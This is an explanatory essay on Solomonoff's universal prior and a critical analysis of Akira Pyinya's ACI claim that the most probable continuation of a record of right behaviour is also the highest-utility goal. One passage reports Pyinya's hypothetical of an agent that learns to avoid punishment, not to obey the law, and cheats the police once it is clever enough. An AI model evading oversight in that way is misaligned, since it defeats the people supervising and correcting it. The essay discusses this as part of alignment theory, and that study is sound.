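# Is the Most Probable Continuation Also the Best Choice under a Universal Prior?

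## What does a universal prior say about how a sequence will continue?

A universal prior assigns a probability to every finite sequence of symbols before any data come in. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in 1964 as a general answer to the problem of induction, which is how to get from what one has observed to what one should expect. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives short programs more weight than long ones. Once someone has seen the start of a sequence, the prior determines how probable each possible continuation is.

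Such a rule does not measure how good a future would be. However, in *ACI #3: The Origin of Goals and Utility*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Akira Pyinya (2023) argued that the most probable continuation is also the future with the highest expected utility in one special case, when the sequence records the observations and actions of an agent that has done the right thing at every step. The claim is part of Pyinya's model of agents, Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), in which an agent acts by following precedent. If the claim is correct, prediction alone would be enough to give an agent its goals. Whether it is correct depends on how the prior converts the lengths of programs into probabilities.

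### Programs and the reference machine

A program, in this theory, is a finite string of 0s and 1s, and its length is the number of bits in it. It runs on a variant of the Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, give a clean definition of the variant that suits sequences, the monotone machine. It reads an input tape from left to right without going back, writes an output tape from left to right without erasing, and uses work tapes for its calculations. Its output can therefore only grow, as needed for data that arrive over time.

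A universal machine can simulate any other machine. It first reads a code that describes the other machine, then processes the rest of its input as that machine would. The theory uses one fixed universal machine, called the reference machine, to measure the length of every program. A different choice of reference machine gives different lengths.

For this to work, the code must show where it ends and the input to the imitated machine begins. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a standard trick. For example, the five-bit description 10110 has length 5, which is 101 in binary and so has three digits. The encoded version is three 1s, a 0 to end the count, then 101, then the description: 111 0 101 10110. A machine that reads this from the left gets the number of digits in the length, then the length, then the description, so it can stop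 where the description ends.

Codes of this sort are prefix-free, meaning that none of them is the beginning of another. Troiani and Murfet call a program minimal for a sequence $x$ when the machine has read exactly that program at the moment it writes the last bit of $x$. The minimal programs for $x$ are also prefix-free. If one were the beginning of another, the machine would finish writing $x$ before it had read all of the longer program, so the longer program would not be minimal.

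Each program of length $\ell$ gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the probability that a run of fair coin tosses, with heads for 1 and tails for 0, begins with the program. If the set of programs is prefix-free, no run can begin with two of them, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality. For instance, the strings 0, 10 and 110 have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which sum to 7/8. Without the restriction, the sum could not serve as a probability, because the $2^n$ strings of length $n$ already have a total weight of 1, and there are infinitely many lengths.

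### Two ways to build the prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence, $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print $x$ and halt. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random digits has to contain them all. No algorithm computes $K$ for every sequence, because some of the shorter programs may not have halted yet, and there is no general way to tell whether they ever will. One can keep finding shorter programs for $x$ without ever being sure of having found the shortest.

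$K$ uses one program per sequence. The universal prior uses all of them:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

$U$ is the reference machine, and the sum runs over all minimal programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$. The star means that the output may continue after $x$, so these programs need not halt, unlike those in the definition of $K$. $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output starts with $x$ when coin tosses fill its input tape.

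Rathmanner and Hutter show that the preference for short programs doesn't have to be put in by hand, because it follows from treating all strings of the same length equally. Suppose every string of some large length $L$ has the same probability, $2^{-L}$. If a string begins with a program of $k$ bits, the remaining $L-k$ bits can be anything, since the machine has already finished its work by then. There are therefore $2^{L-k}$ strings that begin with the program, and their total probability is $2^{L-k} \times 2^{-L} = 2^{-k}$. This is larger for shorter programs because more strings begin with them.

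The shortest program usually supplies a large share of the sum, so $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$. But Hutter (2005) warns in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that $2^{-K(x)}$ need not predict as well as $M(x)$. The proofs about prediction multiply probabilities from one step to the next, and this multiplication is exact for $M$ but not for $2^{-K(x)}$.

Leonid Levin later defined a universal prior in a different way, as a weighted average of hypotheses. A hypothesis here is a rule that gives a probability to every sequence. For example, "the coin is fair" gives probability $2^{-n}$ to each sequence of $n$ bits. "0 and 1 alternate forever, starting with 0" gives probability 1 to 010101 and probability 0 to 011. The average covers every rule whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, including rules that allow the sequence to stop.

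Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, explain in a few lines why the sum over programs is such an average. Every program that produces output consists of a code for some machine followed by that machine's own input. So one can group the programs by machine. Within a group all programs share the factor $2^{-\ell(c_i)}$, where $c_i$ is the code for machine $i$, and what remains is the probability $P_i(x)$ that this machine prints $x$ when it gets random input:

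$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(c_i)}\,P_i(x)$$

A machine that copies its input to its output represents the fair-coin hypothesis, because its output is the same random bits it receives, and a machine that ignores its input and prints 0101... represents the hypothesis that the bits alternate. Wood and colleagues also prove the converse, that every mixture of the required kind is the program sum of some universal machine, so the two constructions yield the same set of priors.

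Pyinya uses the mixture in its more common form, where a hypothesis $\mu$ has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. (The post writes $H$ for $K$ and allows alphabets of more than two symbols.) This version agrees with the program sum up to a constant factor. Long-run results still hold despite that factor, but two priors that differ by a factor of two may disagree about which of two continuations is more probable when the probabilities are close.

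### From the prior to a prediction

Once someone has observed $x$, the probability that $y$ comes next is

$$M(y \mid x) = \frac{M(xy)}{M(x)}$$

This is ordinary conditional probability. Conditioning on $x$ eliminates the programs whose output conflicts with $x$ and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. When the prior is written as a mixture, each hypothesis gains or loses weight by Bayes' theorem, according to how well it predicted $x$.

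The most probable continuation of a given length is the $w$ of that length that maximizes $M(w \mid x)$. Since $M(w \mid x) = M(xw)/M(x)$ and $M(x)$ is the same for every candidate, this $w$ also maximizes $M(xw)$. The length has to be fixed because extending a continuation can never make it more probable. Picking the most probable symbol at each step may not produce the most probable continuation. For example, if 0 comes next with probability 0.6 and is then followed by 0 or 1 equally often, while 1 comes next with probability 0.4 and is always followed by another 1, then picking symbol by symbol starts with 0 and gives a pair with probability 0.3, although the pair 11 has probability 0.4.

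We can compare the continuations 01 and 00 when the history is 010101. The real sum has infinitely many terms, so we use an invented reference machine on which only four kinds of program matter, with made-up program lengths.

| Program | Bits needed to print 010101 | Bits needed for two more symbols | Next two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 for ever | 10 | 10 | 01 |
| Print 010101, then 0s for ever | 14 | 14 | 00 |
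| Print 010101, then stop | 13 | none will do it | none |
| Copy the input (8-bit code plus the bits to copy) | 14 | 16 | any pair |

The repeating program and one version of the copying program both produce the continuation 01, so $M(01010101) = 2^{-10} + 2^{-16} = 65/65536$. For the continuation 00, $M(01010100) = 2^{-14} + 2^{-16} = 5/65536$. The ratio is 13 to 1 in favour of 01. Counting only the shortest program for each continuation would give $2^{-10}/2^{-14}$, or 16 to 1, so the longer programs shift the odds even in this tiny example.

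Calculating the probabilities themselves requires $M(010101)$, which is $2^{-10} + 2^{-14} + 2^{-13} + 2^{-14} = 80/65536$. The probability of 01 is therefore 65/80, or about 81 per cent, and the probability of 00 is 5/80, or about 6 per cent. The pairs 10 and 11, which only the copying program can produce, get 1/80 each. These four probabilities add up to 72/80. The remaining tenth is the share of the program that prints the history and stops. Hutter points out that $M$ always has such a gap, because some programs print $x$ and then stop printing. A prior with this gap is called a semimeasure. One can rescale $M$ to close the gap, but then an algorithm can no longer approximate it from below.

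If 01 comes next, it rules out both the program that switches to 0s and the program that stops. The repeating program then has 64/65 of the remaining weight, and the probability of another 01 rises to nearly 99 per cent.

### How good the predictions are

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this improvement occurs whenever the data come from a computable source. The total error of $M$'s predictions over infinitely many steps stays below a finite bound that grows with the complexity of the source, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

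A fixed sequence such as 0101... without end shows why. The product of the probabilities that $M$ gave to each correct symbol is $M$ of the whole stretch so far. This product never falls below $2^{-10}$, because the ten-bit repeating program contributes that much at every length. A product of infinitely many numbers below 1 can stay above a positive floor only if the numbers approach 1 quickly. The probability that $M$ puts on anything other than the correct symbol, summed over the entire infinite sequence, is therefore at most $10 \ln 2$, or about 6.9.

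When a source involves chance, the correct prediction is a probability, and the error is the difference between the probability that $M$ gives and the true one. Hutter states that, for binary sequences, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant, where $\mu$ is the source. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this bound is about 347 plus the constant. The theorem holds for any computable source, provided, as Lang notes, that the source never stops.

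That is a strong guarantee for such a weak assumption, but it limits only the total error and leaves open when the errors occur. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a source that emits a long simple stretch and then switches to a complicated pattern. $M$ will predict the simple stretch well and then do badly for a while, which the bound allows because such a source has high complexity. No one can run the method exactly, since $M$, like $K$, is uncomputable. Pyinya accepts this and treats an agent with unlimited computing power as the ideal case.

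### Why the likeliest outcome is not automatically the best choice

Decision theory starts from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an option is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if one takes the option:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a choice between 10 dollars for certain and a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars. If utility equals money, the gamble is the better option, with an expected utility of 50. If the chance of winning were only 20 per cent, the most likely result of the gamble, by four to one, would be winning nothing. Its expected utility would still be 20, twice that of the certain 10 dollars.

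They make the same point about prediction with a medical case. A test shows a 10 per cent chance of cancer. Missing a real cancer is a loss of 1 on some scale, and treating a healthy patient is a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ if the doctor acts as if the patient has cancer, and $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ (misprinted in the treatise as 0.01) if the doctor acts as if the patient is healthy. So the doctor should act on the less likely diagnosis.

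The most probable continuation also need not be the best one. Suppose 01 is worth 1 to an agent and 00 is worth 100. Under $M$, 01 is still more probable than 00 by 13 to 1, because the program lengths have not changed. But an agent that could bring about either one ought to bring about 00. If the two values were swapped, the agent ought to choose 01, even though $M$ would stay the same. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, avoids this problem by combining a universal prior with an external reward.

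Pyinya defines the utility of a continuation as the probability that it is right if it occurs. This puts utility on the same scale as the probability that the continuation occurs, but the two are different quantities. A rare continuation might be almost certainly right, while a common one might be right only half the time. For the most probable continuation to also have the highest utility, something about the precedent, or about how $M$ weighs it, has to make the two rankings agree.

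## What is the argument that the most probable continuation is the best choice?

Models of rational agents usually take a utility function as given. AIXI, for example, maximizes the rewards it receives from its environment, regardless of what those rewards are for. Pyinya instead starts from examples of right behaviour and tries to derive the utility function from them.

*Beyond Rewards and Values*, the post that introduced ACI, gives the motive for the argument. Many people expect that building an AI system with human values will take two steps. First, someone writes down a value function or has a machine learn one from human behaviour. Then an agent such as AIXI maximizes it. Pyinya doubted that anyone could get the value function right. People do not fully understand their own values, so a function they write down may be wrong. A machine may also learn the wrong function, because behaviour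 alone does not determine a unique reward function, a problem for which Pyinya cites the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. For example, someone who eats too much cake may want cake more than health, or may want health and be bad at pursuing it.

An ACI agent has a record of observations and actions in which everything was right, and it tries to do the same in new situations. It has no value function and no separate reward channel. Pyinya chose the name because common-law courts similarly decide new cases by following old ones.

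Such records might come from evolution. Pyinya pointed out in a reply to a commenter on *(A Failed Approach) From Precedent to Utility Function* that every ancestor of a living organism survived long enough to reproduce. An organism therefore inherits the results of behaviour that worked. People can also supply the examples. *Beyond Rewards and Values* describes a human-controlled robot that makes paperclips, trading for its raw materials and obeying the law. An ACI agent learns from recordings of this robot. The recordings don't present obeying the law as a means to more paperclips, so the agent learns both to make paperclips and to obey the law, along with which takes priority when they conflict.

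An agent like this has no goal to begin with. But people find it natural to think in goals and convenient to calculate with utilities, so Pyinya set out to define both in terms of the examples. The informal argument is that if an agent has always done the right thing, it will probably keep doing so by behaving the same way, at least in environments it has already experienced. Its goal should therefore be a future that resembles the precedent as closely as possible. Since the precedent is a sequence, that future is its best continuation, and finding it is a prediction problem.

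### The definitions

An agent interacts with an unknown environment in numbered steps. At step $k$ it receives an observation $x_k$ and takes an action $y_k$. A history is everything that has happened before some step $t$:

$$h_{<t} = x_1y_1\,x_2y_2 \ldots x_{t-1}y_{t-1}$$

Pyinya calls such a sequence a world when it continues past the present to some later step $n$. A world is therefore a history plus a continuation. The worlds an agent compares all share the same history, so choosing between worlds amounts to choosing between continuations, and $w$ can stand for either.

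In an invented example, a driver meets a series of traffic lights. The observation is 0 for red and 1 for green, and the action is 0 for stopping and 1 for going. Three steps of good driving (stop at red, go at green, stop at red) give the history 00 11 00. The next step adds 11, 10, 01 or 00.

The judgement function $J$ gives 1 to a history or a world that is right and 0 to one that is not. Pyinya deliberately leaves open what does the judging, which could be natural selection or a human supervisor. A precedent, written $h^*$, is a history to which $J$ gives 1 at every step. For example, 00 11 00 is a precedent only if 00, 00 11 and 00 11 00 are all right. Every initial part of a precedent is therefore also a precedent.

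The definitions use probabilities because everything an ACI agent knows about rightness comes from its precedent. $J$ has a definite value for every continuation, but the agent knows its values only along the precedent. The agent can at most have a probability that a continuation $w$ is right, written $P(J(w)=1 \mid w)$.

A goal for step $n$ is a continuation $w^*$ for which this probability is as high as it can be:

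$$P(J(w^*)=1 \mid w^*) \;\geq\; P(J(w)=1 \mid w) \quad \text{for every } w \text{ that reaches step } n$$

The full definition allows for an agent that has acted since its precedent ended. If the precedent ends at step $t$ and the agent has since taken actions that nobody has judged yet, reaching a later step $m$, its goal must be a continuation of what it has actually done up to $m$. The proof deals with the simpler case in which the agent has not acted since its precedent ended.

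Pyinya then defines the expected utility of a continuation as the very same probability:

$$U(w) = P(J(w)=1 \mid w)$$

The word "expected" is apt because, if being right counts as 1 and being wrong as 0, the average of that number, given $w$, is the probability that $w$ is right. A goal is by definition the continuation with the highest utility, so the only thing left to prove about goals at this stage is how to find them.

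Pyinya adds that this utility obeys the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), which characterise preferences that maximise expected utility. Pyinya says this is easy to prove but omits the proof. It is easy because any ranking of gambles by the average of some fixed number attached to their outcomes obeys all four axioms, so the result does not single out the probability of being right as the number to use.

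Utility belongs to a single continuation, but an agent that follows a policy usually cannot tell which continuation it will get. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for every history, a probability for each action. The value of a policy is the average utility of the continuations to which it may lead:

$$V(\pi, h) = \sum_w U(w)\,P(w \mid h, \pi)$$

(The post uses an integral here and leaves $\pi$ out of the probability.) Suppose a policy leads to three continuations with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their chances of being right are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. The policy's value is $0.45 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.62$.

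Reward is defined last, as the value later in a history minus the value earlier in it. If the agent's next step rules out the worst of those three continuations, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.625 and 0.375 and the value rises to 0.75, so the reward for that step is 0.13. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, instead defines reward first and then defines value as the total reward the agent can expect.

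### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 states that an agent's goal, given a precedent, "equals the most possible continuation of the precedent sequence". The goal is the continuation most likely to be right, and the most possible continuation is the one most probable under the universal prior. The theorem therefore implies that an agent could find its goal by prediction alone.

Pyinya's proof begins with ordinary prediction, where the universal prior gives each continuation $w$ of the precedent $h^*$ the conditional probability $M(w \mid h^*)$. This step assumes that right behaviour has a pattern some program can capture. If the precedent is 00 11 00, short programs that match the driver's actions to the lights keep much of the weight, so going at green is a probable continuation.

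Pyinya adds that this probability is not enough, because an agent may have several right choices while a sequence has only one continuation. When the light turns green, the driver may be right either to go at once or to wait for a pedestrian to finish crossing. A predictor trained on 00 11 00 has to divide its probability between the two. If it gives 70 per cent to going and 5 per cent to waiting, the 5 per cent is the chance that the driver will wait. The chance that waiting would be right if it happened could be much higher.

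To get at that chance, Pyinya writes the judgements into the sequence. After each observation and action comes a mark, which is the value of $J$ at that point. Since every mark in a precedent is 1, the marked sequence for the driver's history is

$$J^+(h^*) = 00\,\mathbf{1}\;\,11\,\mathbf{1}\;\,00\,\mathbf{1}$$

The marked sequence for a continuation starts with the same symbols, followed by marks whose values the agent does not know yet. If the driver waits at the next green light, the sequence is $00\,\mathbf{1}\;11\,\mathbf{1}\;00\,\mathbf{1}\;10\,j$, where $j$ is 1 or 0. The agent wants to know how probable it is that $j$ is 1, which is again a question about how a sequence continues.

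For a longer continuation, Pyinya looks only at the last mark and notes in brackets that if it is 1, all the earlier ones are 1 too. The definition of $J$ does not guarantee this, so it is a further assumption. It means that after one wrong step, every later mark is 0. The history of a driver who runs one red light and then drives perfectly for a year still gets a 0.

Utility now becomes a ratio of two probabilities of marked sequences:

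$$U(w) = \frac{P(J^+(w) \text{ and } J(w)=1)}{P(J^+(w))}$$

On the most natural reading, the denominator is the probability of the precedent with its marks, followed by the continuation with whatever marks it may get. The numerator includes only the cases where the last mark is 1. The equation is the standard definition of conditional probability. Using it here assumes that the universal prior, when conditioned on the marks in the precedent, gives sensible probabilities to later marks.

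For sequences without marks, let $w'$ be the most probable continuation of the precedent, so that $P(w' \mid h^*) \geq P(w \mid h^*)$ for every other $w$. Because every candidate shares that precedent, the rules of probability alone imply that $w'$ also has the highest base probability, $P(w') \geq P(w)$.

The argument must still connect the base probability, which ignores the marks, with the two probabilities in the ratio, which include them. Pyinya's premise is that a program of fixed length could output a row of 1s, so the row has a fixed effect on the prior probability of a sequence. This is somewhat plausible because the instruction "write a 1 after every action" is short, and just as short for ten million steps as for ten. It also seems to add the same number of bits to a program that produces careful driving as to one that produces reckless driving. If marking a continuation as right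 adds the same number of bits for every continuation, the marks might not change the order in which the prior ranks them.

Pyinya expresses the fixed effect as a subtraction:

$$P(J^+(w) \text{ and } J(w)=1) = P(w) - C_1$$

$$P(J^+(w)) = P(w) - C_2$$

with $C_1 > C_2$. The post does not explain the inequality, but a reason is easy to supply. Requiring the last mark to be 1 excludes some of the cases that the denominator includes, so it leaves less probability and the amount subtracted must be larger. The far stronger assumption is that $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, the same for every continuation however probable or improbable it is. Whether a program of fixed length can justify subtracting a fixed amount of probability is the point on which the proof depends most.

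Given the constants, the conclusion follows by algebra. Putting the two equations into the ratio gives

$$U(w) = \frac{P(w)-C_1}{P(w)-C_2} = 1 - \frac{C_1-C_2}{P(w)-C_2}$$

The post goes straight from the constants to the conclusion, which follows from the expression on the right. As $P(w)$ grows, the fraction being subtracted shrinks, so $U(w)$ grows (provided that $P(w)$ is larger than $C_1$, which it must be for the numerator to be a positive probability). For instance, if $C_1$ is 0.03 and $C_2$ is 0.01, a continuation with a base probability of 0.11 has a utility of $0.08/0.10$, or 0.8, while one with 0.05 has $0.02/0.04$, or 0.5. So $U(w') \geq U(w)$ for every $w$, and the most probable continuation is the goal.

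If this reasoning is sound, it proves a stronger result than the theorem. Utility rises with base probability over the whole range, so ranking continuations by probability gives the same order as ranking them by utility, not just the same top choice. An agent choosing between two unlikely continuations could still pick the better one by choosing the more probable one.

### An agent for which everything is right

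Pyinya anticipates the difficulty that an agent might live in carefree circumstances, where whatever it does is right. Its record would then be a precedent, but it would not show what acting rightly requires, because no action was ever wrong.

The reply uses the preference for short programs. A carefree agent, which can do anything, is more likely to follow a simple policy, such as repeating one action or responding to the environment by reflex, than a complicated one. Its precedent would probably be simple too. If the precedent has a complicated structure, the agent was therefore probably not carefree. For example, a driver who stopped at every red light for a year, and for ambulances as well, probably had a reason.

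This lets the precedent carry information about which actions are wrong even though it contains none. But the reply is about likelihood, and it relies on an assumption about how agents acquire their policies. A carefree agent could have picked up an elaborate habit for no reason, and its record would look like that of an agent with strict standards.

### The limits that Pyinya sets

Pyinya claims only that a goal has the highest probability of being right, and that probability may still be low. An agent can achieve its goal and still have done the wrong thing. It may never find out, or find out only much later, as when someone playing a video game learns at the end of a round whether their moves were good. The marks in the proof therefore record whether a history is right, and the agent need not receive them as signals at the time.

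Agents also have too many goals, possibly infinitely many, because the definition gives one for every future step. Pyinya concedes that it would be difficult to compromise between these goals, which can easily conflict. Suppose action A has a 90 per cent chance of being right today, but no two-day plan that starts with A has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right on both days. Action B has an 80 per cent chance of being right today and starts a two-day plan that has an 80 per cent chance of being right on both days. The goal for today is A, but the goal for tomorrow starts with B. Pyinya concludes that an agent cannot act directly on its goals, and therefore turns to expected utility as the better description of behaviour.

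But Pyinya answers "Not really" to the question of whether an ACI agent should simply maximize this utility, because each new precedent changes the utility function. An agent that fixed the function once would soon be optimizing an old version. The difference may be small in a stable environment, where an ordinary rational agent is an acceptable approximation of an ACI agent. In situations that nobody anticipated, the ordinary agent may pursue the wrong thing.

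Computing power causes another kind of change. No real machine can carry out Solomonoff induction, so Pyinya proposes ACItl, a limited version of the agent modelled on a version of AIXI with bounded time and memory. When an ACItl agent gets more computing power, its approximation of the utility function changes, so it may rank the same futures differently even though its precedent is the same.

### How the argument developed

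At first, the model had no goals or utilities. In *Beyond Rewards and Values*, an ACI agent uses Solomonoff induction to work out the probability of each of many possible policies given the agent's past, then draws its next action at random according to those probabilities. If one policy has a probability of 70 per cent and another 30 per cent, the agent acts on the second about three times in ten. Pyinya contrasts this with always taking the most probable action. Theorem 1 later centred the theory on the single most probable continuation.

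The model already included agents that maximize a value function, but only as a special case in which the possible policies are restricted to those that maximize some value. Pyinya also gave an example of two policies that fit the same precedent. An agent may learn to avoid punishment when its teachers wanted it to learn to obey the law, and nobody will see the difference until the agent becomes clever enough to cheat the police. Pyinya's remedy in that post was another period of human supervision, which would add new judgements to the record. A commenter objected that this leaves the source of right and wrong outside the agent, and Pyinya replied that natural or artificial selection provides that source.

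The first attempt at a utility function was *From Precedent to Utility Function*, whose title Pyinya later prefixed with "A Failed Approach". It does not use marks. It asks what one would infer about the agent's policy from the precedent, and what one would infer from a possible future on the supposition that this future was right as well. Each inference gives a probability distribution over policies. The utility of the future is minus the distance between the two distributions:

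$$U(w, h^*) = -D_{KL}\big[P(\pi \mid h^*)\,\|\,P(\pi \mid w)\big]$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so the highest possible utility is zero. A future gets that score if one would learn exactly the same thing about policy from it as from the past.

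The post opens with an apology for "many errors" and a pointer to the rewritten version, but it does not list the errors. An example with invented numbers, which does not come from any published criticism, shows one problem. Suppose there are only two policies and the precedent makes the first 80 per cent probable. A future that fits the first policy very well might raise this to 98 per cent, and one that fits it badly might lower it to 50 per cent. The utilities are about −0.43 and −0.28 bits respectively, so the agent would prefer the future that departs from precedent. This happens because the formula penalises any change in beliefs about the policy, including a change that confirms it.

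The rewritten post replaced this distance with the probability that a continuation is right. This change removed the problem, because extra evidence for the precedent's policy no longer counts against a future. It also introduced the theorem and made the proof necessary. In both versions, the utility function changes as the record grows.

In *ACI#4*, from July 2023, Pyinya extends that idea, arguing that intelligent agents keep developing and updating their values, and that no agent can reliably preserve its original utility function while making itself more intelligent. *ACI#6* introduces a general version of the model for agents that have no clear boundary with their environment. Pyinya classifies this version as descriptive decision theory, which explains how agents behave, and says it does not try to answer what an agent should do, a question Theorem 1 had appeared to answer.

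The eighth post in the series still defines value as the probability of doing the right thing. As in the proof, this value depends on the whole sequence of events, not only on the present state of the world. For example, eating a third apple within an hour is worth less than eating the first, even if the apples are identical. Reward, however, is now the difference in value between two possible worlds that are alike except in one respect, such as whether one gets an apple. The earlier definition compared two moments in the same history. The post contains no new proof. In a comment below it, Pyinya wrote that the older articles "may contain many errors" and that the system was still under revision.

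The ninth post makes the largest change. Let $A$ be a sequence of right examples, $B$ a possible future, and $R$ the event of doing the right thing. Pyinya now defines

$$P(R \mid AB) = M(AB \mid A)$$

The ninth post defines the probability that $B$ is right as the probability that $B$ comes next. The most probable continuation therefore has the highest utility by definition, and marks and constants are unnecessary. The informal part of the rewritten post already equated the two probabilities, but its formal definition kept them separate and the theorem connected them.

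Pyinya argues that this definition has a safety advantage. A machine that pursued a high score whatever the consequences would have to include those consequences in $B$, and its score would fall because a future in which an agent uses extreme means is unlikely to follow a record of ordinary right behaviour.

But the new definition can give a low score to a continuation that is certainly right, which the marks were there to prevent. The probabilities of competing continuations can add up to at most 1, so if going at the green light and waiting for the pedestrian are both certainly right, the ninth post must give at least one of them a probability of a half or less. A long, faultless future will also score very low, because each additional step makes a continuation less probable or at best leaves its probability unchanged. The definition with $J$ has neither problem, since it can give any number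 of continuations a high probability of being right. However, it needs a proof that the most probable continuation is also the one most likely to be right, and the only proof Pyinya has offered is the one with $C_1$ and $C_2$.

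## What must the marks of rightness cost for the proof to work?

Pyinya's proof works only if the marks lower the probability of every continuation by the same amount. Pyinya's only reason for this is that a program of fixed length can write a row of 1s. There seems to be no published critique of this step, so apart from theorems credited to named authors, the objections and calculations below are original, and nobody has checked them independently.

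### What follows if the premise is true

The utility in the proof is $(p - C_1)/(p - C_2)$, where $p$ is the base probability $P(w)$. With $C_1 = 0.02$ and $C_2 = 0.01$, a continuation with $p = 0.10$ has a utility of 0.89 and one with $p = 0.05$ has a utility of 0.75, so the more probable continuation has the higher utility, as the theorem requires.

The formula gives impossible probabilities for less probable continuations. At $p = 0.015$ the numerator is −0.005 and the denominator is 0.005, so the probability of being right is −1. At $p = 0.005$ both are negative and the result is 3. An agent that ranked continuations by this formula would prefer the one at $p = 0.005$ to the one with a utility of 0.89, which is 20 times more probable.

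Such cases are common, because most continuations are improbable. Each step in the traffic-light example can take four forms, so there are 64 continuations of three steps and more than a million of ten steps. The probabilities of all continuations of a given length add up to at most 1, so at most 50 of them can have a probability of 0.02 or more. The base probability also includes the probability of the precedent itself, which lowers it further. If the shortest program for a precedent is 100 bits long, the precedent has a probability of roughly $2^{-100}$, and none of its continuations can have a higher base probability than that.

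Smaller constants would avoid this problem. There are finitely many continuations of any given length, so $C_1$ could be smaller than the probability of the least probable one. But the marks would then make almost no difference. If all probabilities are measured relative to that of the precedent, the least probable of a million ten-step continuations has a probability of at most about one in a million, so $C_1$ must be smaller still. Every continuation with a probability of 0.05 or more then has a utility above 0.9999. The most probable continuation still comes first, but only by a margin in the fifth decimal place. $C_1$ would also have to shrink as continuations got longer, so it could not be one constant for all lengths.

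A more basic objection applies if a single probability distribution covers both what happens and how it is marked. In that case, $p$ is the probability that $w$ happens, and $p - C_1$ is the probability that $w$ happens with every mark equal to 1, so $C_1$ is the probability that $w$ happens with at least one mark equal to 0. The premise makes this probability the same for an ordinary future and a bizarre one. If $C_1$ is 0.02, a continuation with probability 0.10 has a 20 per cent chance of having a 0 among its marks, and one with probability 0.04 has a 50 per cent chance.

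So the premise already assumes that less probable futures are more likely to be wrong, which is very nearly what the theorem is supposed to prove. The formula gave impossible values because different continuations of the same length exclude one another. Their 64 chances of going wrong can therefore add up to at most 1, but $64 \times 0.02$ is 1.28.

### What extra bits do to a probability

By contrast, a fixed-length addition to a program reduces its weight by a fixed factor, because each extra bit halves the weight. If the instruction "write a 1 after every action" adds $c$ bits to every program that produces $w$, it multiplies the probability of $w$ by $2^{-c}$.

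Let $c_1$ be the number of bits it takes to make every mark a 1, and let $c_2$ be the number it takes to mark the precedent and leave the later marks open. The two equations in the proof become

$$P(J^+(w) \text{ and } J(w)=1) = 2^{-c_1}\,P(w)$$

$$P(J^+(w)) = 2^{-c_2}\,P(w)$$

and the utility is

$$U(w) = \frac{2^{-c_1}\,P(w)}{2^{-c_2}\,P(w)} = 2^{-(c_1-c_2)}$$

$P(w)$ has cancelled out. If $c_1$ is one bit more than $c_2$, every continuation has a utility of one half:

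| Base probability | Utility if marks subtract 0.02 and 0.01 | Utility if marks cost one extra bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.015 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 3 | 0.50 |

Multiplication never produces a negative probability, and it works for continuations of any length. But it also gives every continuation the same utility. The theorem remains true as Pyinya states it, since the most probable continuation has a utility at least as great as that of every other. However, a goal is any continuation that no other exceeds in utility, so every continuation is now a goal, including the least probable one and the one in which the driver runs every red light.

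Subtraction would have been correct for logarithms, because adding $c$ bits to a program lowers the base-2 logarithm of its weight by $c$. Pyinya may have carried this rule over from program lengths to probabilities, but does not explain in the post where the subtraction comes from.

Subtracting the same amount from each probability adds a different number of bits in each case. Lowering 0.10 by 0.02 adds $\log_2(0.10/0.08)$, or about 0.3 bits. Lowering 0.05 by the same amount adds about 0.7 bits, and lowering 0.021 adds about 4.4. The number of added bits grows without limit as the base probability approaches 0.02. For the proof to work, the part of a program that writes the marks would therefore have to be longer for improbable continuations than for probable ones, but Pyinya's reason for the premise was that this part has a fixed length.

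### Constant factors leave the order open

The exact tie depends on the idealisation that the marks take the same number of bits for every continuation. In practice, a program might print the behaviour and the marks in one loop, saving a few bits for some continuations but not for others. The theory guarantees only that the saving stays within fixed limits.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, use the relevant technique on sequences in which every bit appears twice. A machine that runs the reference machine and discards every second bit of its output turns any program for the doubled sequence into a program for the original one. Since the reference machine can simulate the new machine, the conversion lengthens the program only by the length of the new machine's code. A second machine does the reverse by printing each bit twice. The doubled and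 original sequences therefore have the same probability under $M$ up to a constant factor.

The same technique works for marks. Suppose a machine that inserts a 1 after every step has a code of $a$ bits, and a machine that removes all marks has a code of $b$ bits. Then

$$M(w \text{ with every mark } 1) \;\geq\; 2^{-a}\,M(w)$$

$$M(w) \;\geq\; 2^{-b} \sum_{\text{marks}} M(w \text{ with those marks})$$

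where the sum covers every way of marking $w$. Both are cases of a theorem that Hutter states in the 2005 paper on computable priors. If $\rho$ is any rule of the kind that the mixture includes, $M$ gives every sequence at least $2^{-K(\rho)}$ times the probability that $\rho$ gives it.

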